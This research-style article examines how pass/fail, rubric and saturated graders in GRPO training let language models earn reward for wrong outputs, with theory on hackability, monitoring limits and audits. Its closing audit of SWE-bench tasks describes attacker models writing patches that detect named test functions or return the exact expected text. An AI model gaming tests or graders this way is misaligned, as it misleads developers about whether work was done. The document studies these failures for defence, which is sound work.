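# Coarse and Saturated Reward Signals as a Source of Reward Hacking

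## How graders score outputs, and what ties and saturation are

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes outputs, a program or a second model gives each output a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Reward hacking happens when a model gains reward in ways that fail to serve, or that damage, the goal its developers intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example: a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter may hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

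Many graders give coarse rewards. Some return only pass or fail, and others are saturated, meaning they give full marks to most outputs. When two outputs tie, or receive equal reward, the reward gives training no basis for favoring either one, even if only one solves the task. Finer scores might help, but they could also just replace one form of reward hacking with another.

### One training step

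The model in training is called the policy: for each prompt it assigns a probability to every possible output. Whatever turns an output into a reward is the grader. A common way to connect the two is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems. For each prompt, GRPO works like this:

1. Sample a group of G outputs from the current policy (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, eight in several of the later experiments).
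2. Grade them, which gives rewards r₁, …, r_G.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage, where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

4. Adjust the policy so that outputs with positive advantage become more probable and outputs with negative advantage less so.

GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage, so a program's one bad line gets the same advantage as its forty good ones. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, but its only information about quality comes from differences between rewards within the group.

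Take a prompt that asks for a function returning the median of a list of numbers. The grader pays 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Of eight sampled programs six pass, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433. Each passing program gets (1 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ +0.577, and each failing program gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ −1.732. (This divides the summed squares by G, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does. Dividing by G − 1 gives +0.540 and −1.620, and nothing below depends on the choice.)

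Suppose the tests contain only lists of odd length. Two of the six passing programs sort the list and return its middle element, which is wrong for lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle elements. Both wrong programs get an advantage of +0.577, the same as the four correct ones. If the grader had caught them, the rewards would have been four 1s and four 0s, with advantages of +1 and −1. Because of the gap in the tests, training reinforces the two wrong programs instead of discouraging them, and it reinforces the correct programs less.

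A wrong output that the grader passes is an accepted error, or false positive. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call the fraction of accepted outputs that are accepted errors the hacked share; in the median group it is two in six. They explain that a pass/fail reward cannot register this share because expected reward is the probability of a correct output plus the probability of an accepted error, and only the sum enters the training objective. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, conclude that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the grader accepts. They add that what counts as wrong depends on what developers want. If developers want valid reasoning as well as right answers, a right answer reached through flawed steps is an accepted error too.

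### Four kinds of grader

A test suite runs the output as code and compares the results with the expected ones. In the median tests, for example, a program gets a reward of 1 only if it passes them all. Graders for mathematics or factual questions often make a single, similar comparison by extracting the final answer and matching it against a reference.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. A judge, meaning a language model that serves as a grader, marks each criterion, and the marks add up to one score. The instructions for writing criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sort them into Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall, the last for common mistakes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, write the reward as

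$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{1}[\text{criterion } k \text{ holds}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where the weight w_k is negative for undesirable properties. For a question about iron tablets, the criteria might be "names stomach side effects" (weight 5), "says when to see a doctor" (3) and "is concise" (2). An answer that meets the first two scores 8/10 = 0.8. Three true-or-false verdicts can come out in eight ways, but this rubric produces only seven rewards: an answer that names the side effects and does nothing else scores 0.5, and so does one that meets only the other two criteria.

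A yes/no judge returns true or false, either for one criterion or for a whole output. With the true/false template that Zhang and colleagues use, the judge must return false if any part of a compound criterion fails. If the criterion is "recommends rest, fluids and a doctor's visit", an answer that recommends two of the three scores the same as an answer that recommends none. With their alternative template, the judge returns an integer from 0 to 10, using 1 to 9 for partial satisfaction.

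Detectors are classifiers that score an output for one property, and developers often use a threshold to turn the score into a flag. For example, a detector might estimate the probability that a program contains special code for recognizing the tests, and flag programs that score above 0.5. Programs scoring 0.03 and 0.48 both go unflagged and earn the same reward, but a program scoring 0.52 is flagged even though its score is close to 0.48.

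A grader's reward resolution is the number of different values it actually gives to outputs that differ in quality. The number of values its scale allows is only an upper limit on this resolution. For example, a judge that scores from 0 to 10 but gives nearly every output an 8 has low reward resolution.

### Ties, uniform groups and saturation

Two outputs for the same prompt tie when they receive the same reward. The tie rate is the share of output pairs for the same prompt that tie, and a uniform group is one in which every output gets the same reward. Eight outputs form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, so both measures are easy to work out by hand:

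| Rewards in the group | Tied pairs | Tie rate | Uniform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| six 1s, two 0s | 15 + 1 = 16 | 57.1% | no |
| four 1s, four 0s | 6 + 6 = 12 | 42.9% | no |
| six 0.8s, one 0.6, one 0 | 15 | 53.6% | no |
| eight 1s | 28 | 100% | yes |
| eight 0s | 28 | 100% | yes |

The group with six 0.8s is an example from Zhang and colleagues, who average the tie rate over groups and separately report the share of groups that are uniform. For these five groups, the average tie rate is 70.7% and the uniform share is 40%. A pass/fail grader produces the fewest ties when it splits a group evenly, so with eight outputs its tie rate is at least 42.9%, however accurate it is.

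When all outputs in a group get the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator of the advantage formula to avoid dividing by zero. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* that a group with identical scores contributes nothing to the update, no matter how many of its outputs were wrong.

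Unlike exact ties, near-ties can produce large advantages in GRPO, because it divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation. If seven outputs score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the advantages are −0.38 and +2.65, the same as for seven failures and one pass. This is one reason to treat nearly equal rewards as ties. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair as tied when its rewards differ by less than a set tolerance.

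Saturation means that most outputs already receive the highest reward. Chen and colleagues call a single group saturated when its mean reward is high and its spread is low, so groups in which every answer fails don't count. In their training run, every answer scored 0.8 or above in 95.5% of the uniform groups, and 0.2 or below in 2.2%.

A single criterion can saturate while the total score still varies. *RuACT* (2026), which presents a method for training with rubrics, calls a criterion saturated when every sampled answer satisfies it and unreachable when none does. Either way, the criterion adds the same amount to every reward in the group, and subtracting the group's mean reward removes that amount. If all eight answers about iron tablets name the stomach side effects, that criterion has no effect on how their rewards compare, even though it carries half the rubric's weight, and raising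 its weight wouldn't help. Only the doctor and concision criteria can still separate the answers.

### Three causes of slack

Slack is the freedom to make an output better or worse without changing its reward. It can come from a scale with too few levels, a property the grader never checks, or a policy that has reached the top of the scale. People often confuse these three sources because each can produce a high tie rate, but they need different fixes.

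A reward scale has too few levels when it discards a distinction already present in the comparison behind the reward. Jayadas and colleagues compared two scales for question answering. Exact match gives 1 if the answer matches a reference answer word for word and 0 otherwise. Word overlap gives partial credit, using the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If the reference is "Marie Curie", both "Curie" and "Albert Einstein" get 0 under exact match. Under word overlap, "Curie" has precision 1 and recall 1/2, so it gets 0.67, while "Albert Einstein" still gets 0.

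A reward can also leave a property unchecked, which is a separate problem. If "Marie Curie" is the only reference, then "Maria Skłodowska", her birth name, scores 0 on both scales because both only compare words. Neither reward scores the searches that led to the answer, so a lucky guess ties with a well-researched reply. Even formal proofs have this problem. Gupta and Joshi note that Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the problem someone meant to pose.

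Rubrics have the same weakness on a larger scale. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge must look for. Criteria that give credit for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to verify correctness or confirm that something is absent carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could be bloated or subtly false. A judge can therefore apply such a rubric correctly and still favor the worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish this from judge error, in which the criterion exists but the judge misapplies it. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes one such error, "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a criterion a high score although the required information or action is entirely absent. Such misjudgments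 also tie right outputs with wrong ones, but a longer scale or rubric won't necessarily fix them because the fault is in the judge's verdict.

A grader can saturate without changing if the policy improves until nearly all its outputs score at the top of the scale. Tests or criteria that separated outputs well early in training stop doing so once nearly every output passes, though they would still separate a weaker model's outputs. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the reward's accuracy among high-quality outputs determines the outcome of training, and a saturated grader doesn't distinguish between those outputs.

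The median example shows why a fix has to match the cause of the problem. Adding one test with an even-length list makes the two middle-element programs fail, so the rewards become four 1s and four 0s. There are still only two reward levels, but they now separate the correct programs from the incorrect ones. If the grader instead keeps the old tests and scores programs by the fraction passed, the two programs that used to score 0 might get 0.5 and 0.25. This lowers the tie rate from 57.1% to 53.6%, but the extra levels only separate programs that the grader was already rejecting. The middle-element programs still pass every test and get full marks, so their advantage barely changes, from +0.577 to +0.563.

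Some repairs add a score level and also check something the rubric had not checked before. For a saturated criterion, *RuACT* has a model propose narrower "child" criteria. It keeps up to three that some current answers pass and others fail, and gives them half of the parent's weight. For example, "names stomach side effects" might get the child "says that taking the tablet with food can ease them".

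### Which ties do harm

Of the 16 tied pairs in the original median group, six consist of two correct programs. If those programs are equally good, they should tie. Ranking them would reward an incidental difference in style, and GRPO's normalization can turn a trivial gap in score into a large advantage. Another pair consists of the two programs that failed. That tie may lose information if one of them was nearly correct, but it doesn't reward incorrect behavior.

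The damage comes from the eight tied pairs that contain a correct program and a middle-element one. (The remaining pair contains the two accepted errors.) Adding the even-length test removes all eight and leaves 12 ties, whereas rewarding the fraction of tests passed removes none of them and leaves 15. The tie rate alone is thus a poor measure of harm. A more useful measure is the number of ties between outputs of different quality, but this can't be calculated from the grader's scores.

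Outside checks can show, imperfectly, whether tied outputs are equally good. The usual check for code is a larger test suite, but Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers inspected programs that passed the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and failed an extended set, only about half were wrong. For open-ended answers, when a group's rewards barely differ, Chen and colleagues measure how many distinct three-word sequences the answers contain and how far apart the answers lie in a numerical representation of meaning. If both figures are low, the answers are near-copies and the tie is unsurprising. Otherwise, they blame the rubric. This check is easy to run, but answers can vary in wording without varying in quality, so eight good answers in eight different styles would count against the rubric.

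*RuACT* tests quality more directly. It used a separate language model judge to score answers from 0 to 1 on the same criterion, without showing it the original verdicts. The judge found some difference between answers in 71% of the cases where every answer had passed, and in 29% of those where every answer had failed. The 71% counts any nonzero difference, and the judge's scores may be partly noise. So answers that all get full marks probably do differ in quality fairly often, but the figure doesn't measure how large the differences are, or how many of them separate a right answer from a wrong one.

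## Theory: what a reward with few levels cannot distinguish

When a right and a wrong output tie, training has no reason to prefer the right one. That alone doesn't explain why a policy would move toward the wrong one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that keeps these two problems apart. They compare a proxy reward, which training maximizes, with a true reward, which measures what the developers want. Write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for the average rewards that a policy π earns. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

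$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Both inequalities are strict, so a tie in either reward does not count as hacking. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that two policies that share the highest proxy reward but differ in true reward do not by themselves amount to hacking.

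A grader that gives some wrong outputs the same score as correct ones can still rank a worse policy above a better one, because a policy is a mixture of outputs. Suppose one policy writes correct programs half the time and programs that fail the tests the other half. Under a pass/fail grader, its proxy reward and true reward are both 0.5. A second policy writes wrong programs that pass the tests 60% of the time and programs that fail them 40% of the time, so its proxy reward is 0.6 and its true reward is 0. Training that moves from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and eliminates every correct program, even though the grader never scores a wrong program above a correct one.

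Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are almost unavoidable. They assume an environment with finitely many states and actions, and two rewards that each score some policies higher than others. If policies can mix actions in any proportion, the rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically. A reward that merges two levels of quality doesn't meet this condition, nor does a step function that approximates a smooth true reward. Restricting the comparison to nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

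Coarse rewards can be safe when the set of policies is smaller. In one of their examples, a robot picks a fixed set of rooms to clean. The attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, but the proxy gives 1 for each. This proxy is unhackable because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen. In this example, ignoring the differences in value between rooms is harmless until one of them outweighs the value of cleaning an additional room.

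The definition requires only that a harmful move exist. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackable rewards need not lead to hacking, because training may never make that move.

### When training favors accepted errors

Moya and colleagues work out when training does make it. They sort outputs into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N), with probabilities p_G, p_H and p_N. The total probability of acceptance, which is also the average reward, is p = p_G + p_H, and the hacked share of accepted outputs is q = p_H/p.

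The analysis assumes a pass/fail grader that never changes and that accepts every correct output. It also assumes gradient flow, an idealized form of training that follows the exact gradient of the average reward in infinitely small steps. Real training takes finite steps, estimates the gradient from samples and often adds other terms, so a particular run can depart from the tendency the equations describe.

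They track the log-odds of the hacked share, z = log(p_H/p_G), which is zero when correct outputs and accepted errors are equally likely and rises with q. For each group S, let s_S be the gradient of log Pr(S): the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise that group's probability fastest in proportional terms. Writing ż for the rate of change of z, they derive

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

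Hack bias comes from rewarding the errors themselves, which make up a fraction q of the accepted outputs and contribute that fraction of the upward push. The term is never negative. For fixed directions s_H and s_G it grows with q, so as errors become more common among accepted outputs, it does more to increase their frequency.

Leakage comes from rewarding correct outputs. The difference s_G − s_N is the direction that favors correct outputs over rejected ones, and developers hope training will follow it. Leakage is positive if moving in that direction also favors accepted errors over correct outputs. In the median example, suppose the rejected programs don't sort the list, the middle-element programs only sort it, and the correct programs sort it and handle even lengths separately. An update that mainly strengthens sorting could help the middle-element programs more than the correct ones,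 because the correct ones also need the extra step. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it opposes hack bias and may outweigh it.

A growing hacked share does not always mean fewer correct outputs, because acceptance is growing too. Correctness falls only when

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

The left side of the inequality is the correctness lost as the accepted outputs shift toward errors, and the right side is the correctness gained as more outputs pass. Moya and colleagues prove that the inequality holds at some moment during gradient flow if and only if the flow passes through two policies that meet Skalse's definition, where reward rises and correctness falls from the first policy to the second.

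They checked the equation in a small simulation with eight prompts, 48 possible outputs per prompt and four shared parameters. Acceptance started at two thirds. Leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4q, where q is the hacked share, so the hacked share should initially grow if it starts above 25%. Reward and correctness rose together when the hacked share started at 10%. Correctness rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%.

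They then kept the starting share at 30% and changed only the rejected outputs. With leakage of +1, correctness rose briefly and then fell, while with leakage of −3 it kept rising. The number of accepted errors and their reward were the same in both cases. So the number of ties a grader produces, or even the number that involve errors, doesn't determine whether training will raise or lower correctness.

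### Three outputs and two learning rules

The smallest case has one prompt and three possible outputs, one from each group. Each output has its own adjustable number θ, called a logit, and a softmax turns these into probabilities:

$$\Pr(S) = \frac{e^{\theta_S}}{e^{\theta_G}+e^{\theta_H}+e^{\theta_N}}$$

Here leakage is always −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the equation reduces to

$$\dot z = p(1-p)(2q-1) = (1-p)(p_H - p_G)$$

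The hacked share grows exactly when it is above one half. The correct output and the accepted error both earn a reward of 1, but the more common one is rewarded more often, so gradient flow raises each one's logit in proportion to its current probability. With p_G = 0.2 and p_H = 0.3, the correct output's logit rises at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and the accepted error's at 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The error's logit therefore gains on the correct output's at a rate of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

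The formulas also show when correctness itself begins to fall:

| p_G | p_H | Hacked share | Rate of change of log-odds | Rate of change of p_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 40% | −0.05 | +0.063 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 60% | +0.05 | +0.032 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 67% | +0.03 | −0.0018 |

In the middle row, the hacked share grows while correct outputs also become more likely, because both gain probability from rejected outputs. In the last row, only 10% of outputs still fail, so little probability is left to gain from them, and accepted errors gain probability that correct outputs lose.

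Moya and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism, not as a rule for every neural network. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds the same effect in an idealized version of GRPO. When several correct approaches earn equal reward, the one that is most likely at the start eventually replaces the others.

A different learning rule gives a different result. Rad and colleagues consider updates that carry a penalty for moving the policy's probabilities away from their values just before the update. For small steps this leads to replicator dynamics, an equation also used to describe natural selection:

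$$\dot p_i = p_i\,(A_i - \bar A)$$

A_i is the advantage of output i, and Ā is the average advantage over the policy's outputs. (This sets the learning rate to 1.) Dividing by p_i and subtracting the equation for one output from that for another cancels Ā, which leaves

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = A_H - A_G$$

If the correct output and the accepted error receive the same reward, the right side is zero and the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If they start at 0.2 and 0.3, they end at 0.4 and 0.6 once the rejected output has lost all its probability. The accepted error's share of their combined probability stays at 60%, whereas gradient flow on independent logits would have increased it.

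Replicator dynamics preserves exact ties but amplifies small differences. If the accepted error's advantage exceeds the correct output's by a constant δ, the ratio of errors to correct outputs grows by a factor of e^{δt}. With δ = 0.01, an error that begins as 1% of accepted outputs reaches 50% at about t = 460 and 99% at about t = 919. If the correct output had the same extra advantage instead, the ratio would shrink at the same rate.

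Such a difference can arise even when every passing output earns exactly 1. Li and colleagues study a policy with three actions and two rewards of equal worth, such as one for correctness and one for brevity. One action always earns the brevity reward, while another aims for correctness and sometimes fails. They prove that GRPO, averaged over its random sampling, ends up choosing the reliable action from any starting point. In one calculation, it did so even though the other action began nine times as likely. Similarly, an error that passes and is easy to produce may beat a correct method that is hard to carry out, because the method's failed attempts lower its average reward.

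In real training, GRPO's normalization can turn a tiny difference in reward into a large difference in advantage once rejected outputs become rare. The ratio also moves randomly even when rewards are exactly tied, because each group is a limited sample. Rad and colleagues liken this movement to genetic drift. Its typical size shrinks with the square root of the group size.

### Three limits on what training data can reveal

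Moya and colleagues prove three limits on a developer's ability to find accepted errors by monitoring training when reward alone cannot separate them from correct outputs. They let the monitor use every prompt, output, verdict, gradient and set of parameters from training, and exclude only information about correctness from outside the grader.

The proofs compare labelings, which are complete rules for which outputs count as correct. A labeling is admissible if it marks as wrong every output the grader rejects. Training uses only the grader's verdicts, so relabeling accepted outputs does not change the record.

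This rules out guaranteed detection. Every accepted output is correct under one admissible labeling and some are errors under another, but both labelings produce the same records with the same probabilities. Any alarm based on those records therefore goes off equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that some accepted outputs are errors doesn't make it possible to identify them. If the accepted outputs include both correct ones and errors, swapping all their labels leaves the record unchanged, so a monitor that relies on the record makes the same predictions. Each prediction about an accepted output is right under one labeling and wrong under the other, so under at least one of them the monitor is wrong about accepted outputs at least half the time.

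The same swap shows that no method using only the training record can guarantee what Moya and colleagues call selective control under both labelings. Selective control means making accepted errors less likely without making correct outputs less likely. An update that achieves this under one labeling makes correct outputs less likely under the swapped one. The result also applies to the common penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which limits how far the probability of errors can move but not in which direction.

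These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every admissible labeling, so some monitors may still work in practice. Someone who knows what a median is can read the middle-element programs and see that they are wrong, but only by using knowledge that isn't in the tests.

Audits add such knowledge deliberately. An audit reveals the true label of an accepted output, and Moya and colleagues use audits to correct each training update:

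1. Audit some accepted outputs and collect the errors.
2. Estimate the direction in parameter space that would make those errors more likely.
3. Remove the part of that direction that lies along the reward gradient.
4. Add a step the opposite way along what remains.

Because of step 3, the correction leaves the current growth of total acceptance unchanged, so any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct outputs. Their proof of selective control assumes that the audits are accurate and cover every error the policy produces, and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the reward.

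They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced an accepted error. The model first learned from examples that were 30% correct outputs, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected outputs. After 20 rounds of GRPO without the correction, 99.4% of its answers to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the audits covered every accepted output, and 95.2% when they covered a quarter of them.

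The starting examples contained as many correct outputs as accepted errors, so the three-output model would predict no movement toward either. Copying a hint is probably easier to do reliably than applying the rules, which would explain why GRPO moved so far toward errors. The good result with a quarter of the audits may also depend on the task, since the errors were probably much alike, and auditing some errors reveals less about the rest when they are varied.

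### What a third grade reveals

Adding levels to the grader could also provide information. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) examines how much information this would add when a judge marks several criteria. In Cole's model, each mark is a pass or fail that comes from comparing a hidden score with a fixed cutoff, and developers see only the mark.

A stretch multiplies every hidden score's distance from the cutoff by the same factor. With a cutoff of 0 and a factor of 1.5, a score of −0.4 becomes −0.6 and a score of 0.2 becomes 0.3. No score crosses the cutoff, so every verdict stays the same. Collecting more outputs, or checking which criteria tend to pass together, doesn't help detect the stretch. This part of the argument holds for any distribution of scores.

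If the judge can also answer "partially met", for a reward of 0.5, there is a second cutoff below the pass mark, say at −0.5. The score that moved from −0.4 to −0.6 then drops from partially met to not met, so the stretch now changes the reward.

Cole proves that a third grade reveals every stretch of a criterion if the hidden scores follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution before and after the change, and if the cutoffs don't move. With a single cutoff τ, the pass rate depends only on (μ − τ)/σ, where μ is the mean hidden score and σ its standard deviation. One criterion, before and after a stretch by a factor of 2, illustrates the problem:

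| | Mean above pass mark | Standard deviation | Fully met | Partially met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before stretch | 1 | 1 | 84.1% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| After stretch | 2 | 2 | 84.1% | 9.2% | 6.7% |

With pass/fail grading, the pass rate is 84.1% in both cases. In this example, adding a lower cutoff one unit below the pass mark creates three grades. The share of outputs in each grade gives a second equation, and the two equations determine μ and σ.

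Under these assumptions, adding a fourth or fifth grade removes no further stretch. Every criterion needs its own third grade, though, because a pass/fail criterion can still stretch without being detected. Without the Gaussian assumption, the guarantee is weaker, because scores on any scale with a finite number of levels can move within a grade without changing any mark.

One kind of change stays hidden even if the judge reports exact scores. Cole assumes that each criterion's score depends on a shared factor, roughly the judge's overall impression of quality, plus independent noise. Some criteria are more sensitive to this factor than others. Ordinary improvement changes the factor's average or spread. If a policy learns a style that merely sounds more competent, and the style raises each criterion's score in proportion to its sensitivity, the scores have exactly the distribution that real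 improvement would give. Unlike a stretch, this shift can raise the reward, so training may favor it.

### How well Cole's model fits real judges

Cole tested these ideas with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO. A larger Qwen model judged its answers on seven criteria for MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and SciBench (college-level science), and on four for HealthBench (health conversations). Cole estimated the distribution of the hidden scores from early answers in the first two domains, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5.

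All 14 stretches changed the three-grade distribution and, as the mathematics requires, left the pass/fail distribution unchanged. With 1,024 answers and a 5% false-alarm rate, a statistical test would detect the change at least 96.5% of the time on MATH and 97.7% on SciBench. These figures are upper limits on a real monitor's detection rate, because the test uses the exact distributions, which no real monitor would have. When Cole stretched the realized scores directly, the three-grade results again changed, but no pass/fail verdict did.

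Cole constructed two policies for MATH to illustrate the shift that no scale reveals. Their predicted accuracy differed by 18.25 percentage points, but their rewards were the same. Each response received one of three grades on each of seven criteria, and the two policies had the same probability of producing each of the 2,187 possible combinations of grades.

The model's assumptions held only approximately. On MATH and SciBench, treating improvement as a change in one shared factor predicted the marks better than assuming no change. On HealthBench it predicted them worse, perhaps because different medical tasks improve in different ways. The cutoffs also moved during training, by several times more than sampling noise would explain, and the proof holds only if they stay fixed. Cole did not compare the judge's marks with human ones.

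Four searches through real outputs failed to find a natural case in which quality fell while the marks looked exactly like improvement. One search came fairly close. Reweighting the outputs raised the reward by 3.07 percentage points and cut accuracy by 4.40, but the search required a loss of at least 5. In another, selecting answers for presentation alone also raised accuracy, by 5.66 points. The hidden shift is possible in principle, but there is no evidence yet that ordinary training finds an exact version of it. The stretches were also artificial. They show that a third grade preserves information, but not that a policy trained on three grades hacks less.

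### Random errors and repeatable errors

Despite all these gaps, models often learn well from imperfect pass/fail graders. Theory offers one explanation for the case where the grader's mistakes are random. Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate, the probability that a wrong output passes, and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate, the probability that a correct output fails. If each mistake depends only on the prompt and on whether the output is correct, a correct output earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

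$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If tests randomly pass 20% of wrong programs and fail 10% of correct ones, correct programs get an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so J = 0.7. Correct programs still score higher on average, but by a smaller margin than with a perfect grader.

Rad and colleagues show that the sign of J determines the direction of learning in an idealized version of GRPO that averages over all possible samples and takes very small steps. When J is positive, wrong outputs disappear. When it is zero, the policy has no systematic direction, and when it is negative, wrong outputs replace correct ones. The size of J mainly affects speed. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader. In experiments on Python problems with artificially flipped rewards, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

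The speed rule is approximate for GRPO. Gupta and Joshi note that learning scales exactly with J when advantages are rewards minus the group mean, and that dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, adds another factor. They also collect results that limit the optimistic conclusion. In one experiment, flipping the rewards of 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on MATH-500 only slightly, from 75.85% to 72.02%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

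Random grading errors can lower final accuracy as well as slow training. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) analyzes training with a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model. The errors weaken the reward signal but not the penalty, so training settles at a lower accuracy than it would with a perfect grader. The policy still ends up better than the starting model as long as J is positive.

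None of this covers errors that a policy can repeat at will. When errors are random, every wrong output to a prompt has the same chance of passing, so the policy gains nothing by learning one wrong output over another. But when a test suite has a gap, the same wrong program can pass every time, as the middle-element program does on the odd-length tests. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call errors systematic when they depend on the content of the output, and point out that their rate can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them.

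Suppose a policy writes 100 different wrong programs equally often, and two of them always pass. If no correct program fails, the false-positive rate is 2% and J is 0.98, which suggests almost perfect conditions for learning. Once training removes the 98 wrong programs that fail, the only wrong programs left are the two that pass, so the false-positive rate is 100% and J is 0. The grader hasn't changed, but it no longer gives correct programs any advantage over the remaining errors. What happens to those errors next depends on how common they are, how easily the model can produce them and how its parameters link them to correct programs, none of which the original 2% rate measures.

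## Audits of code test suites

A wrong program that passes every time it is submitted can survive training, so it matters how many real test suites have gaps that allow one. Researchers have looked for these gaps mainly in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a bug report or feature request (the issue) and the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a patch (a set of changes to that code) without seeing the tests, and the patch must pass all of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two kinds of tests, those that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, and those that already pass and should keep passing. Each task also has a reference fix, the patch that the project's developers adopted. Many training environments for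 coding agents use the same format, with the test result as the reward.

### How an audit works

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, audited 49 of the tasks as follows:

1. A language model acts as the attacker. It sees the issue, the tests that the fix should turn from failing to passing, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It then proposes up to three patches that should pass without solving the issue.
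2. The patches in which the attacker has enough confidence run against the task's full test suite.
3. A text comparison removes passing patches that merely copy the reference fix. For the rest, another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which of them the issue describes. The script runs on the reference fix and on each patch.

If any result differs, Rajan calls the task hackable. (Skalse and colleagues apply the word to a pair of rewards instead.) In the median example, a script that tried the list 1, 2, 3, 4 would get 2.5 from a correct program and 2 or 3 from one that returns the middle element, revealing an error that tests with only odd-length lists miss.

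The comparison matters because an attacker sometimes solves the task while trying to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks, but on three of them its only passing patch was the reference fix. Excluding those three leaves 11 hackable tasks (22.4%), whereas counting every pass would have given 28.6%. Some of the remaining patches were blatant cheats. One checked whether either of two named test functions was running and behaved correctly only then. Another returned the exact text the test expected, whatever the input.

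With the same instructions, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8%. The test suites were the same, so a hackability rate depends on both the tests and the attacker.

| Attacker | Tasks passed | Tasks with a patch that differs from the reference | Tasks where it differs on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
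| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 to 33 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, reference fix hidden | 22 to 28 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

When Rajan hid the reference fix, 28 of the attacker's 91 passing patches matched it, compared with 6 of 141 when the attacker could see the fix it had to avoid. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one, though Sonnet 5.5 may also have memorized some of the fixes. A policy in training doesn't see the reference fix either, so the 32.0% figure from the hidden-fix condition is probably more relevant, but a policy also gets far more attempts than this attacker did.

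### Differences that are not errors

A patch can differ from the reference fix and still be correct, because issues leave many choices open. In one Django task, the issue concerned an empty list of fields. The reference fix handles any empty collection, while one of Sonnet 4's patches handles only the empty list, which is all the issue required.

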